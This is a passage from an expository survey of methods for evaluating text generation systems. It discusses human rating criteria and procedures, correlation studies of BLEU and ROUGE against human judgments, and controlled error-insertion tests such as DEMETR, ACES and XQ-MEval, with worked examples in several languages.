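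The criteria also depend on the task. According to Yang and colleagues, dialogue papers stand out for having raters judge how engaging and appropriate a reply is, and summarization papers for having them judge whether a summary repeats itself. In question-answering papers, raters mostly judge whether the answer is correct. Raters in safety research also judge bias and harm.

### Three senses of "appropriateness"

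Howcroft and colleagues define appropriateness as the degree to which a text "is appropriate in the given context/situation", without specifying what makes it appropriate. Their example questions cover judgments as different as whether a generated question fits with the others, whether the choice of words suits the target reader, and whether a text takes account of parents' emotional state. They also found papers that called evaluations of appropriate content "coherence" or "correctness". *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* groups appropriateness with overall quality and humanness, as a general opinion of the text.

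At least three separate questions are involved: whether the text fits the context, whether it uses the right register (level of formality), and whether it respects cultural norms. Suppose an older customer writes to a Turkish bakery, using the polite *siz* for "you", to ask what to take to the neighbours for the holiday at the end of Ramadan. Each of these replies has one fault:

| Reply | Fits the context | Right register | Respects cultural norms |
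|---|---|---|---|
| "We open at eight." | no | yes | yes |
| "Get baklava", with the informal *sen* | yes | no | yes |
| "You could take a bottle of wine", with *siz* | yes | yes | no |

A rater who scores appropriateness as a single item might give all three replies 2 out of 5. The developers would then know that something was wrong but not what to fix. The first reply doesn't answer the customer, the second uses the wrong form of address, and the third ignores that alcohol is an unsuitable gift for a Muslim religious holiday. Register and cultural norms overlap because politeness is cultural, but a system can get one right and the other wrong.

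### A questionnaire for Cantonese, Japanese and Turkish

Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Modern Large Language Models on Low-Resource and Morphologically Rich Languages*, asked raters to score cultural appropriateness as a separate item. They recruited three native speakers for each language, all with a background in linguistics or translation, and trained them on a few examples. The raters saw the prompt and the model's text, without knowing which model had written it, and gave scores from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

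| Item | What it asks | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency and grammar | Is the text well formed, grammatical and idiomatic? | all tasks |
| Factual accuracy or adequacy | Does the text convey the right information? In dialogue, is it a valid and relevant reply? | all tasks |
| Cultural appropriateness | Does the text respect cultural norms and context? | dialogue and translation |

Raters gave incomprehensible texts a 1 and could add comments. The researchers averaged the three scores. The raters mostly ranked texts similarly, with an average correlation of 0.76.

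Native speakers wrote the users' lines in the dialogues. In one, a Japanese user asks how to apologize to a grandmother for not visiting without sounding rude. In another, a Cantonese user makes a joke with wordplay. Many replies could be good, so the researchers wrote no reference texts for this task and relied on the ratings. Separate rating items are useful here because a reply can earn 5 for fluency and 2 for cultural appropriateness.

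The questionnaire is a good model for other languages, with some changes. Its first item combines grammar with idiomatic usage, so a developer can't tell from a low score which one failed. Raters would mark down both the informal bakery reply and the one about wine under the same cultural item. For dialogue, they also gave one overall score for appropriateness and helpfulness. Some faults don't clearly belong under any one item. For example, weaker models used a Mandarin possessive particle in Cantonese text, which one rater might count as poor fluency and another as the wrong variety for a Cantonese reader. Separate items for grammar, natural wording, register and cultural norms would solve most of these problems.

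But more items mean more work. The study had 1,855 texts per language, from 265 prompts and seven models. At a minute per text, reading them all would take each rater 31 hours, or 93 hours per language. Asking everything at once can also affect the answers. Van der Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters' answers about different criteria tended to rise and fall together when the questions appeared side by side. Asking about one criterion at a time reduced this, but it requires raters to read every text several times.

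### Rating procedures and the effort they take

Researchers also have to decide how raters will record their judgments. There are five common procedures:

| Procedure | What the rater does | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | Picks a point on a short scale for each criterion | One reading, and one choice per criterion |
| Direct assessment | Gives a score from 0 to 100 | Quick per score, but each text needs many scores |
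| Pairwise comparison | Reads two texts and picks the better one | Two readings per choice, and many possible pairs |
| MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) | Marks every error and gives its category and severity | Highest per text |
| Error Span Annotation | Marks every error as minor or major, then gives a score from 0 to 100 | Similar to MQM, with no categories but one extra score |

Five-point Likert scales were the most common choice in 2018. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend seven points, each with a clear description, and several questions per criterion, because one question rarely captures something as complex as fluency. Without descriptions, raters can give different scores to text they consider equally good. For grammaticality, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) defines 5 as entirely correct, 4 as having a few minor errors, 3 as having obvious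 errors that affect the expression of the sentence, 2 as having many severe errors, and 1 as full of errors. In the 2024–2025 papers, yes-or-no judgments had become slightly more common (26%) than Likert scales or pairwise comparisons (22% each).

WMT adopted direct assessment in 2016, in a version where raters compared a translation with a reference text and so didn't need to know the source language. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, write that direct assessment is reliable when each text gets 15 or more judgments. Evaluating 100 sentences from ten systems would therefore require at least 15,000 scores. As systems improved, the method began to rank high-quality human translations below machine output, and WMT introduced MQM in 2021.

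Raters make a simpler decision in pairwise comparison, but ten systems form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair on 100 sentences takes 4,500 choices. Researchers can collect only some of these comparisons and use an algorithm such as TrueSkill to work out the ranking.

Song and colleagues tested what is lost when raters skip the error marking. Professional translators rated the same Chinese-to-English and English-to-German translations with MQM and with pairwise comparison, where a translation got 1 penalty point if the rater found it worse than the other and 2 if much worse. Pairwise comparison cost about a third less than MQM, and the two methods gave the same winner in nine of ten pairs of systems. In the tenth, MQM showed a small but statistically significant difference that pairwise comparison did not. Pairwise comparison also produced more ties on individual passages (19% and 16% for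 the two language pairs, against 7% for both with MQM). It therefore seems good enough for finding the better system, unless the systems are very close or the developers want to know what went wrong.

The study also found a weakness in MQM. When two translations contained the same error, translators who saw them separately often marked it in only one. They marked the same words in both translations 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. In a side-by-side version of MQM, these figures rose to 68% and 79%. The side-by-side ratings came a year later, so practice may explain some of the increase, but it is so large that most of it probably comes from seeing both translations together.

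The choice of procedure can also change how bad an error looks. Take a German medicine leaflet with the sentence *Nehmen Sie die Tabletten nicht vor dem Essen ein* ("Do not take the tablets before meals"), and the faulty translation "Take the tablets before to eat". An annotator would mark two errors:

| | MQM | Error Span Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing "do not" | accuracy, major: 5 points | major |
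| "before to eat" | fluency, minor: 1 point | minor |
| Score | 6 penalty points (0 is best) | anything from about 10 to 60 (100 is best) |

The MQM score uses WMT's usual weights of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, so once annotators agree on the errors, the formula determines the score. In Error Span Annotation, they still have to choose a score themselves. An annotator thinking about editing might choose 60 because changing a few words would repair the sentence, while one thinking about the patient might choose 10 because a patient who followed the translation would do what the leaflet forbids.

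With fixed weights, however, a translation with the correct instruction but seven minor errors would get 7 penalty points, one more than the translation that could harm the patient. The questionnaire of Xia and colleagues would score fluency and accuracy separately, perhaps 3 and 1. In a pairwise comparison, a rater who knows German would choose a clumsy but correct translation over the dangerous one, but would not record the reason.

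## Correlation studies: BLEU and ROUGE against human ratings

In a correlation study, researchers score a set of texts with a metric, have human raters score the same texts, and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. WMT's metric contests do this every year. Researchers have to decide what to ask the raters, whether to compare single texts or whole systems, and which systems to include, and these decisions can change the result as much as the choice of metric does.

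### From wind forecasts to chat replies

In 2009, Reiter and Belz, in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, extended their work on wind forecasts, in which readers had given each text a single score. This time 14 experienced forecast readers scored clarity and accuracy separately. The texts came from six systems and the original forecasters, and three meteorologists wrote references from the raw weather data. These are the Pearson correlations across the seven sources of text:

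| Metric | Clarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | 0.70 | -0.12 |
| BLEU | 0.58 | -0.28 |
| ROUGE-SU4 (pairs of nearby words) | 0.43 | -0.31 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.40 | -0.38 |

The negative figures are due in large part to one system, which put numbers into fixed phrases. Readers ranked it second for accuracy, but it came last on every metric. Among the five sources that expressed the same content, BLEU's correlation was 0.86 with clarity and 0.50 with accuracy. So BLEU looked usable for comparing wording when the content is fixed, but there were only five data points, and Reiter and Belz say that none of their correlations would pass a strict significance test. Accuracy also matters more to readers than clarity. In an earlier evaluation, when readers found one forecast easier to read and another more accurate, they preferred the accurate one overall in 55% of cases and the easier one in 18%.

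Conversation is harder for overlap metrics because good replies vary so much. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of someone who suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and proposes something active, while the system's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies make sense, but they share no words.

Twenty-five volunteers rated five replies to each of 20 Twitter conversations, and did the same for conversations about technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. For single replies on Twitter, the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.34 for BLEU and 0.12 for ROUGE-L. On Ubuntu, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.05, too low to distinguish from zero. Even the 0.34 reflects little phrase matching, because only four replies had a BLEU score noticeably above zero and the rest differed only through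 smoothing. For the two-word version of BLEU, removing punctuation and very common words cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.20.

*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) tested 21 metrics on systems that turn database entries about restaurants and hotels into sentences. Three crowdworkers rated each of 2,460 outputs for informativeness, naturalness and quality. The highest correlation between any overlap metric and the human ratings of single sentences was 0.30. In one example, a system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", and the reference was "the donatello has internet". Raters gave the system's sentence 6 out of 6 on all three criteria, but the overlap metrics, converted to the same scale, averaged 1.4.

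The metrics agreed more closely with human ratings on bad output. For sentences that people considered uninformative, correlations with informativeness were between 0.3 and 0.5, compared with at most 0.2 for the rest. But few sentences were bad, so this hardly affected the overall correlations.

Novikova and colleagues also concluded that metrics are reliable for whole systems, which is more than their data support. They had only three comparisons, each between two systems. Overlap scores were higher for the more informative system in all three, but for the system with the higher quality rating in only one. In one of the other two, the system with more overlap had been trained to maximize BLEU and ROUGE.

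### Reiter's review

In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU scores and human ratings from 34 papers. He took his standard for judging them from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a stand-in for survival, such as the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. A German institute that assesses treatments takes a stand-in seriously only if its correlation with the real outcome is at least medium, which Reiter sets at 0.70. He counts 0.85 or more as high.

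Most system-level correlations for translation were medium or high. Correlations were poor for single translations, and they were poor at both levels for text generated from data. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU to diagnose translation systems during development, but not using it for other tasks, for single texts or as the main test of a scientific hypothesis.

His objection to hypothesis testing rests largely on how much the correlations varied under similar conditions. WMT compared BLEU with human rankings of news translations every year, and these are some of the results for one pair of languages:

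| Year | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | -0.43 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

WMT's switch from a rank correlation to Pearson's in 2014 may explain some of the variation, but not the jump between 2012 and 2013. Anyone who relied on BLEU for English to German in 2014 because of its 0.83 correlation the year before would have been badly misled.

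Reiter found candidate papers by searching titles in a single archive in June 2017, so he missed some. He later read several of these, including the one by Novikova and colleagues, and found them consistent with his conclusions. His review doesn't cover ROUGE.

### ROUGE and summaries

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, tested ROUGE on the task it was made for. Three experts scored summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems on four criteria. Consistency here means what other researchers call faithfulness, and relevance means that the summary selects the important content. The metrics had 11 reference summaries per article, far more than usual. These are Kendall correlations at system level:

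| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.25 means that ROUGE-1 and the experts ranked about 62% of pairs of systems in the same order for coherence. Random ordering would match the experts on 50% of pairs, and ROUGE-L matched them on 54%. Overlap metrics mostly don't measure how one sentence leads to the next. For example, the Bottom-Up system scored 0.41 on ROUGE-1, and copying the first three sentences of the article scored 0.40. The experts gave the copied sentences 4.16 out of 5 for coherence and Bottom-Up 2.73.

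The higher figures for consistency need a different explanation. The metric in the last row of the table uses no reference and measures only how much a summary copies from the article in long stretches, yet it matched the consistency ratings better than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 did. Most systems at the time copied heavily, and copied sentences rarely contain invented facts. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that this made overlap metrics look better at judging consistency. If so, the correlation should weaken for newer systems that rephrase more.

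Five crowdworkers also rated every summary, but their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts', so no metric could have agreed closely with both groups. Fabbri and colleagues tested the metrics against the experts' scores. This was sensible because the crowdworkers often gave similar scores on all four criteria, even when a summary had an obvious fault in only one. But a research team that could afford only crowdworkers might have reached quite different conclusions about ROUGE.

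### How one bad system can raise a correlation

In an invented example, people rate five of six translation systems almost equally, and the metric's scores for those five are unrelated to the ratings. The sixth system is terrible.

| System | People | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 31 |
| B | 71 | 34 |
| C | 72 | 32 |
| D | 73 | 30 |
| E | 74 | 33 |
| F | 30 | 12 |

Pearson's correlation is exactly 0 for systems A to E, but 0.98 with F included. The metric separates a terrible system from decent ones, which a developer could do by reading a few sentences, but it doesn't help in choosing among the other five. If the metric had given F 50 instead of 12, the correlation would have been -0.98. Kendall's correlation is less sensitive and rises only from 0 to 0.33 when F is added.

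Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found this effect in WMT's results for 2019. To identify outliers, they computed

$$z = \frac{s - \text{median}(s)}{1.483 \times \text{median}\big(|s - \text{median}(s)|\big)}$$

for each system's human score $s$ and removed systems with $z$ above 2.5 or below -2.5. They used medians because a very bad system shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation, which can hide it. In the invented case, $z$ is -18.7 for F and no more than 1.1 in size for any other system.

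Removing two of the 22 English to German systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81. For English to Kazakh, it fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The largest drop was for YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the source instead of a reference, which fell from 0.92 to -0.01 for English to German.

Removing outliers can also hide a metric's mistakes. For Gujarati to English, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 without the outlier, a poor system that most metrics had scored too high. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers and recommend plotting the scores.

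Correlations computed on very few systems are unreliable even without outliers. For German-to-English translation, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth but -1 on the top four, although the two groups differ by only one system.

### ITEM: six Indian languages

Most of this evidence comes from English and other European languages. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025) built a test set called ITEM for Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu. For each language they took 150 English sentences to translate and 150 BBC news articles to summarize. Three systems did each task, which produced 5,400 texts in all.

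Two native speakers of each language rated every text from 1 to 5, using two criteria for translations and four for summaries. The raters were between 17 and 22 years old, knew English and had finished at least high school. To check their ratings, five other people rated 20 texts per task and language. Each main rater came within one point of the five-person average between 76% and 93% of the time. This test is lenient, since a rater who always answered 3 would pass on every text with an average between 2 and 4.

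Kulkarni and colleagues then compared 29 metrics with the average of the two ratings. Several metrics had many possible settings, including 48 for ROUGE, and the researchers report the best one. For ROUGE, that was the recall version of ROUGE-2 with very common words removed. BLEU-3 counts sequences of up to three words, and BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context, as represented by a neural network. DeepSeek-V3 was the best of the language-model judges that rated both tasks. These are Pearson correlations for single texts:

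| | Faithfulness | Focus | Coverage | Coherence | Adequacy | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-3 | 0.125 | 0.161 | 0.156 | 0.087 | 0.210 | 0.276 | 0.169 |
| chrF | 0.222 | 0.240 | 0.256 | 0.120 | 0.200 | 0.266 | 0.217 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.258 | 0.248 | 0.279 | 0.141 | 0.189 | 0.246 | 0.227 |
| BERTScore | 0.208 | 0.239 | 0.251 | 0.119 | 0.244 | 0.310 | 0.229 |
| COMET | 0.214 | 0.240 | 0.251 | 0.204 | 0.267 | 0.339 | 0.253 |
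| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.251 | 0.289 | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.311 | 0.379 | 0.290 |

The first four criteria apply to summaries and the next two to translations. Focus means leaving out irrelevant material, and coverage means including the important points. The overall figure is the average of the six.

All of these correlations are low. If the scores were normally distributed, a metric with a correlation of 0.290 would order two random texts as the raters do about 59% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.169 about 55%. DeepSeek-V3 is clearly better than BLEU, but neither is reliable enough for a developer to decide whether a particular Tamil summary is good. The ROUGE figure is also slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best of 48 settings using the same ratings they then used to calculate the reported correlation.

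At system level, most metrics, including BLEU, ranked the three systems in the same order as the human ratings did, though ROUGE got one of the three pairs wrong for summaries. Three systems have only six possible orders, so a random ranking would match the human one a sixth of the time. Kulkarni and colleagues nevertheless take the result as confirmation that automatic metrics work well for ranking systems.

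### Why the correlations are so low

Noisy ratings are an obvious suspect. Suppose each rating is the text's true quality plus a random error, with variance $V$ for quality and $E$ for one rater's error. Two raters share only the quality, so the correlation between them is $\rho = V/(V+E)$. Averaging their ratings halves the error variance. A metric that measured quality perfectly would then have a correlation with the average of

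$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V + E/2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}}$$

In ITEM, the correlation between the two raters ranged from 0.40, for the coherence of Bengali summaries, to 0.86, for the coverage of Gujarati ones. Even a perfect metric could therefore reach a correlation of at most 0.76 to 0.96. At the lowest limit, correcting for noise in the ratings would raise DeepSeek-V3's correlation only from 0.290 to 0.38, and BLEU's from 0.169 to 0.22. Noise therefore explains at most a small part of the metrics' low correlations. It explains even less in the dialogue study of Liu and colleagues, where two random halves of the raters had a correlation of about 0.95.

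This calculation makes the ratings look somewhat better than they were, because Kulkarni and colleagues first removed texts on which the raters strongly disagreed, leaving 5,175 of the 5,400. They removed only 4% of the texts, but strong disagreements have a large effect on a correlation. If two raters give five texts the scores 1 and 1, 2 and 3, 3 and 2, 4 and 4, and 5 and 5, their correlation is 0.90. Adding a sixth text that one rater scores 1 and the other 5 lowers it to 0.43.

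Removing the texts that raters disagreed on probably also raised the metrics' correlations. An average of 3 from ratings of 1 and 5 is a poor measure of a text's quality, so a metric has no clear target to match. Removing a text is reasonable if the disagreement came from a careless click. But raters also disagree about texts that are hard to judge, such as a fluent summary with one doubtful claim, and developers most need help with those. The size of the effect is unknown because the published correlations cover only the remaining texts, which are easier than the ones a metric would face in use.

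Removing texts with extreme ratings lowered the overall correlation only slightly, from 0.169 to 0.160 for BLEU-3 and from 0.290 to 0.276 for DeepSeek-V3.

Most of the gap must come from the metrics and the texts. If most outputs are fairly good, as in the study by Novikova and colleagues, there isn't much difference in quality for a metric to detect. The references cause problems too. In ITEM, raters liked GPT-4o mini's summaries best in all six languages. These summaries averaged 222 to 268 tokens, while the BBC references averaged 136 to 195. Extra words lower precision but not recall. This is probably one reason a recall version of ROUGE did better than BLEU on summaries but not on translations, which were about as long as their references.

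### The case for BLEU

Human evaluation can be expensive. Reiter and Belz describe a trial of computer-generated letters to smokers that took 20 months and cost £75,000. More typical studies of how texts affect people's performance cost about £20,000 and took six months. Once references exist, computing BLEU costs almost nothing, so a developer can run it after every change. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same number.

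BLEU scores also don't depend on which raters are available. In the first wind-forecast experiment, one expert's scores averaged 4.17, compared with 3.06 across all experts. That expert rated four texts from one system and only one from another, which may have given the first system an unfair advantage. Developers can avoid this problem with a large, balanced panel, but not by asking two colleagues for their opinion.

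These are good reasons to use BLEU for weeding out bad ideas, its original purpose. It works best when the systems are similar in design but far apart in quality. Mathur and colleagues think BLEU's low correlations at WMT before 2013 may have come from strong rule-based translation systems, which people liked but which used different words from the references. Once most systems were neural networks, the correlations were usually high.

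They also used all pairs of systems at WMT 2019 to check how large a difference in BLEU has to be before human scores differ significantly too. When the BLEU difference was statistically significant but under 3 points, human scores showed no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Between 3 and 5 points, that was still true of about a quarter. Papers typically reported gains of 1 or 2 points. When BLEU showed no significant difference, people still preferred one of the systems in half of the pairs, so a developer who trusted BLEU would also have discarded real improvements.

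The stronger objection is that other metrics are just as easy to compute. chrF needs the same references and gives the same score every time. It made fewer errors than BLEU in these comparisons, and it correlated better with human ratings on all four criteria in SummEval and overall in ITEM. BLEU's remaining advantage is that many older papers report it, but their scores are comparable only when the test set and settings are the same.

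### What a correlation cannot show

A correlation doesn't show that a metric measures what the raters were judging. In the study by Novikova and colleagues, the number of words in the sentence correlated best with informativeness, at 0.33 for one system. Longer sentences often contain more facts, but adding empty words would raise the count without telling the reader anything new. BLEU and ROUGE have the same weakness, which becomes serious when developers train a system to increase its score.

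Correlation with human ratings also doesn't show which faults a metric can detect. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore altered the reference texts in controlled ways and measured how far the scores of COMET, ROUGE and BERTScore fell. They swapped or deleted names, changed numbers, negated verbs, replaced words with synonyms or antonyms, and shuffled words or sentences. For summaries, they also removed a sentence or added one on another topic.

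In translation, all three metrics fell most when words were shuffled. For summaries, COMET fell most when a sentence was missing and ROUGE when an irrelevant one was added. COMET hardly reacted to synonyms or to paraphrases that native speakers had approved, as a good metric should. Negating a verb can reverse a sentence's meaning, but it markedly affected all three metrics only in Tamil and Telugu, and scores stayed fairly stable in the other four languages. Tamil and Telugu often build the negative into the verb, while Hindi adds a short separate word, so the difference may be partly due to how much of the text changes.

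A metric's agreement with human ratings doesn't show that it measures usefulness. Reiter found only one paper that compared system-level BLEU scores with how well people performed a task, and all of its correlations were low or negative. People's ratings can also differ from their performance. Reiter and Belz describe an experiment in which medical staff preferred graphs of patient data to written summaries but made the right decision more often with the summaries. A metric that matched their preferences perfectly would have ranked the less useful format higher.

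Finally, a correlation covers only the questions that raters answered. Raters in these studies judged clarity, accuracy, fluency, coherence and similar criteria, but no study had a separate item for cultural adequacy. A metric could match all of their ratings and still give a high score to the reply that recommends wine for the end of Ramadan.

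## Controlled tests with deliberate grammatical errors

The bad texts in a correlation study usually have several faults at once. An ungrammatical translation may also be too short and leave out a name, and any of these faults could have lowered its score. To avoid this problem, researchers can run a controlled test like the one by Kulkarni and colleagues, inserting one known error into a text and scoring both versions. The versions differ only in that error, so any change in the score must come from it. Researchers can also make as many examples as they need of an error that is rare in real output.

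Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, designed 34 such changes for six writing tasks and tried them on 25 metrics. Their changes for fluency turn "He doesn't know how to bake" into "He don't know how to bake", and "We play badminton every evening" into "We badminton every evening play". Fifteen computer science graduates gave each kind of change a penalty from 0 to 10. The researchers then compared the fall in the human score $h$ with the fall in the metric's score $f$, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

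$$s = \big(h(p') - h(p)\big) - \big(f(p') - f(p)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the original text and $p'$ the altered one. If the human score falls by 0.3 and the metric's score by 0.1, $s$ is -0.2, so the metric penalizes the change too little. No metric reacted correctly to every change. BERTScore was among the metrics that correlated best with human ratings, but its score fell too little when words were jumbled or negations were added.

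But the human penalties are a weak standard for grammar. The graduates had to say how much a change would alter a sentence's meaning or essence, and the error in "He don't know" hardly alters either, so a metric that doesn't penalize this error could look accurate. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) adds that some metrics use only a narrow part of their scale. If all of a metric's scores lie between 0.8 and 0.9, it will seem to penalize errors too lightly even when it ranks every text correctly.

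Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators*, had avoided this problem by testing only the order of the scores. They took 3,479 sentence pairs and added random insertions, deletions and grammatical errors. A good metric should score the original highest and give lower scores as the damage increases. The paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which figures belong to this test, so each metric has two possible rank correlations: 0.47 or 0.22 for BLEU, 0.53 or 0.26 for ROUGE, and 0.72 or 0.74 for a neural network trained to judge sentence similarity. The network was clearly better in either case.

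### DEMETR

Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, built a larger test of 31,000 examples for translation into English. They took 100 sentences from each of ten languages, corrected Google's translations where necessary, and inserted 35 kinds of change, most of them errors. For example, "She announced" became "Her announced" (wrong case), and "were both found" became "are both found" (wrong tense). They counted how often each metric gave the damaged version a lower score:

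| Severity | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | chrF | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as an added "not" | 80.3% | 76.9% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| Major, such as a wrong tense | 83.4% | 81.0% | 90.9% | 96.2% |
| Minor, such as a wrong case or swapped words | 72.5% | 47.1% | 81.2% | 98.5% |
| All errors | 78.7% | 66.6% | 87.5% | 98.1% |

Each level of severity also includes errors that aren't grammatical, such as wrong names or misspellings. ROUGE-2's 47.1% is low partly because five of the 13 minor errors change only punctuation, spacing or capital letters, which the usual ROUGE program ignores. If ROUGE-2 missed all of those, it caught about three quarters of the rest.

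A tie between the original and altered translations counted as a miss, and overlap metrics often tie when a translation uses different words from the reference. Suppose the reference is "The committee did not approve the plan" and a system writes "The panel rejects the proposal". Changing "rejects" to "reject" doesn't affect BLEU or ROUGE, since the reference contains neither word. Removing a word that isn't in the reference can even raise BLEU. When Karpinska and colleagues removed one adjective or adverb, overlap metrics and similar ones lowered the score in only 54% to 84% of cases.

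Detecting an error is also easier than judging how serious it is. Take a translation of 20 words that matches the reference exactly, and make one change:

| Change | Severity in DEMETR | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong case in the first word | minor | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Wrong tense in mid-sentence | major | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Wrong number in mid-sentence | critical | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
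| Two neighbouring words swapped in mid-sentence | minor | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

BLEU falls furthest for the swapped words, although a reader can easily work out what the sentence meant. The wrong number could mislead a reader completely, but it lowers the score exactly as much as the wrong tense. The wrong case lowers it less only because the error is in the first word, which belongs to four of the n-grams that BLEU counts, while a word in mid-sentence belongs to ten.

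BERTScore has a similar weakness despite its high detection rate. Karpinska and colleagues divided each metric's drop in score by its drop when they replaced the whole translation with a full stop. For BERTScore, the result was 0.33 for lowercasing the sentence, but only about 0.10 for a wrong verb aspect (as in "is being unable" for "has been unable") and 0.04 for a wrong number.

### When an error matches the reference

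A challenge set is a collection of examples that each test a metric on one difficulty. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) presents one with 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. Each example has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and a worse one. Most of the 68 difficulties concern meaning, because translation systems had already become fluent and because errors of meaning can be dangerous in medicine or law. But the set also includes agreement errors.

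One example translates "I have a shopping bag; it is red" into German. The reference uses *Einkaufstüte*, a feminine noun, so "it" is *sie*. The correct translation uses *Einkaufsbeutel*, which is masculine, so "it" has to be *er*. The ungrammatical translation combines *Einkaufsbeutel* with *sie*, a mismatch a German speaker would notice at once. But because *sie ist rot* matches the reference word for word, the ungrammatical translation gets a BLEU score of 0.51, while the correct one gets 0.23. ROUGE-1 also scores the ungrammatical translation higher, at 0.71 to 0.57. Both metrics measure overlap with the reference, not whether the words in a sentence agree with each other.

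### One wrong ending in Polish

Polish nouns change their endings according to their role in the sentence, but *kakao* ("cocoa") is an exception and stays the same. Karpinska and colleagues found a sentence in WMT's data that had *kakaa* instead, and rejected it as ungrammatical. To see what such an ending does to a score, take the reference *Codziennie rano pije kubek gorącego kakao* ("Every morning she drinks a mug of hot cocoa") and change one word at a time:

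| Change | What a Polish speaker would notice | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| *kakao* to *kakaa* | Wrong ending, but the meaning is clear | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| *pije* to *piję* | Grammatical, but now "I drink" | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| *kakao* to *mleka* | Grammatical, but now "milk" | 0.64 | 0.84 |

An annotator would probably mark *kakaa* as a minor error and the other two as major. As with the Turkish endings, BLEU scores a word with the wrong ending the same as an unrelated word, while chrF gives credit for the shared letters.

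But chrF scores *kakaa* higher than *piję* because of word order. If the phrase about cocoa comes first in both the reference and the translation, as Polish allows, the version with *kakaa* falls to 0.49 on BLEU and 0.90 on chrF, the same as for *piję* in the table. A Polish speaker would still find *kakaa* the less serious mistake.

### XQ-MEval: equal errors, unequal scores

The same number of errors can also lower a score by different amounts in different languages. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *XQ-MEval* for translation from English into nine languages. They started with professional translations of 102 sentences and had GPT-4o insert serious errors one at a time by adding information, omitting it, changing the meaning or leaving a phrase in English. Native speakers removed the examples in which the change hadn't worked or had affected the rest of the sentence. Six languages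 had two reviewers each, who agreed on at least 96% of examples, while Lao, Sinhala and Vietnamese had one each.

The researchers combined these errors to make translations with anywhere from zero to five of them. Under MQM, a translation with three of these errors loses 15 points in any language. The automatic scores were less consistent. These are the languages with the lowest and highest averages at five errors, for three of the metrics:

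| Metric | Language | 1 error | 3 errors | 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU | Japanese | 81.1 | 55.2 | 35.8 |
| spBLEU | Sinhala | 86.2 | 67.1 | 53.3 |
| chrF++ | Chinese | 74.5 | 54.3 | 41.7 |
| chrF++ | Vietnamese | 90.4 | 76.0 | 67.9 |
| COMET | German | 87.4 | 75.8 | 64.4 |
| COMET | Sinhala | 92.5 | 85.9 | 79.6 |

spBLEU is a version of BLEU that uses the same program to split every language into word pieces. A Chinese translation with one error gets a lower chrF++ score than a Vietnamese translation with three, probably because Chinese words are so short that one error affects a large share of the character sequences. COMET, a trained metric, also scores a Sinhala translation with five errors above a German one with three.

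Developers often average a metric over many languages to compare systems, and these gaps distort the average. *XQ-MEval* proposes converting each score $x$ to $z = (x - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that language. Over nine languages, this raised the Kendall correlation between COMET's average and the intended quality from 0.89 to 0.93.

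The translations are equal in quality only by their MQM scores. The native speakers checked individual errors and didn't rate the finished translations, so five errors may bother a Japanese reader more than a Sinhala one. Some of the gap could reflect a real difference in quality, but this seems unlikely to explain a difference of 17 points on spBLEU. The test also leaves out grammatical errors, because the researchers wanted errors comparable in all nine languages. Chinese, for example, has no case endings, so an error like *kakaa* has no equivalent there.

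### Tasks where grammar is the point

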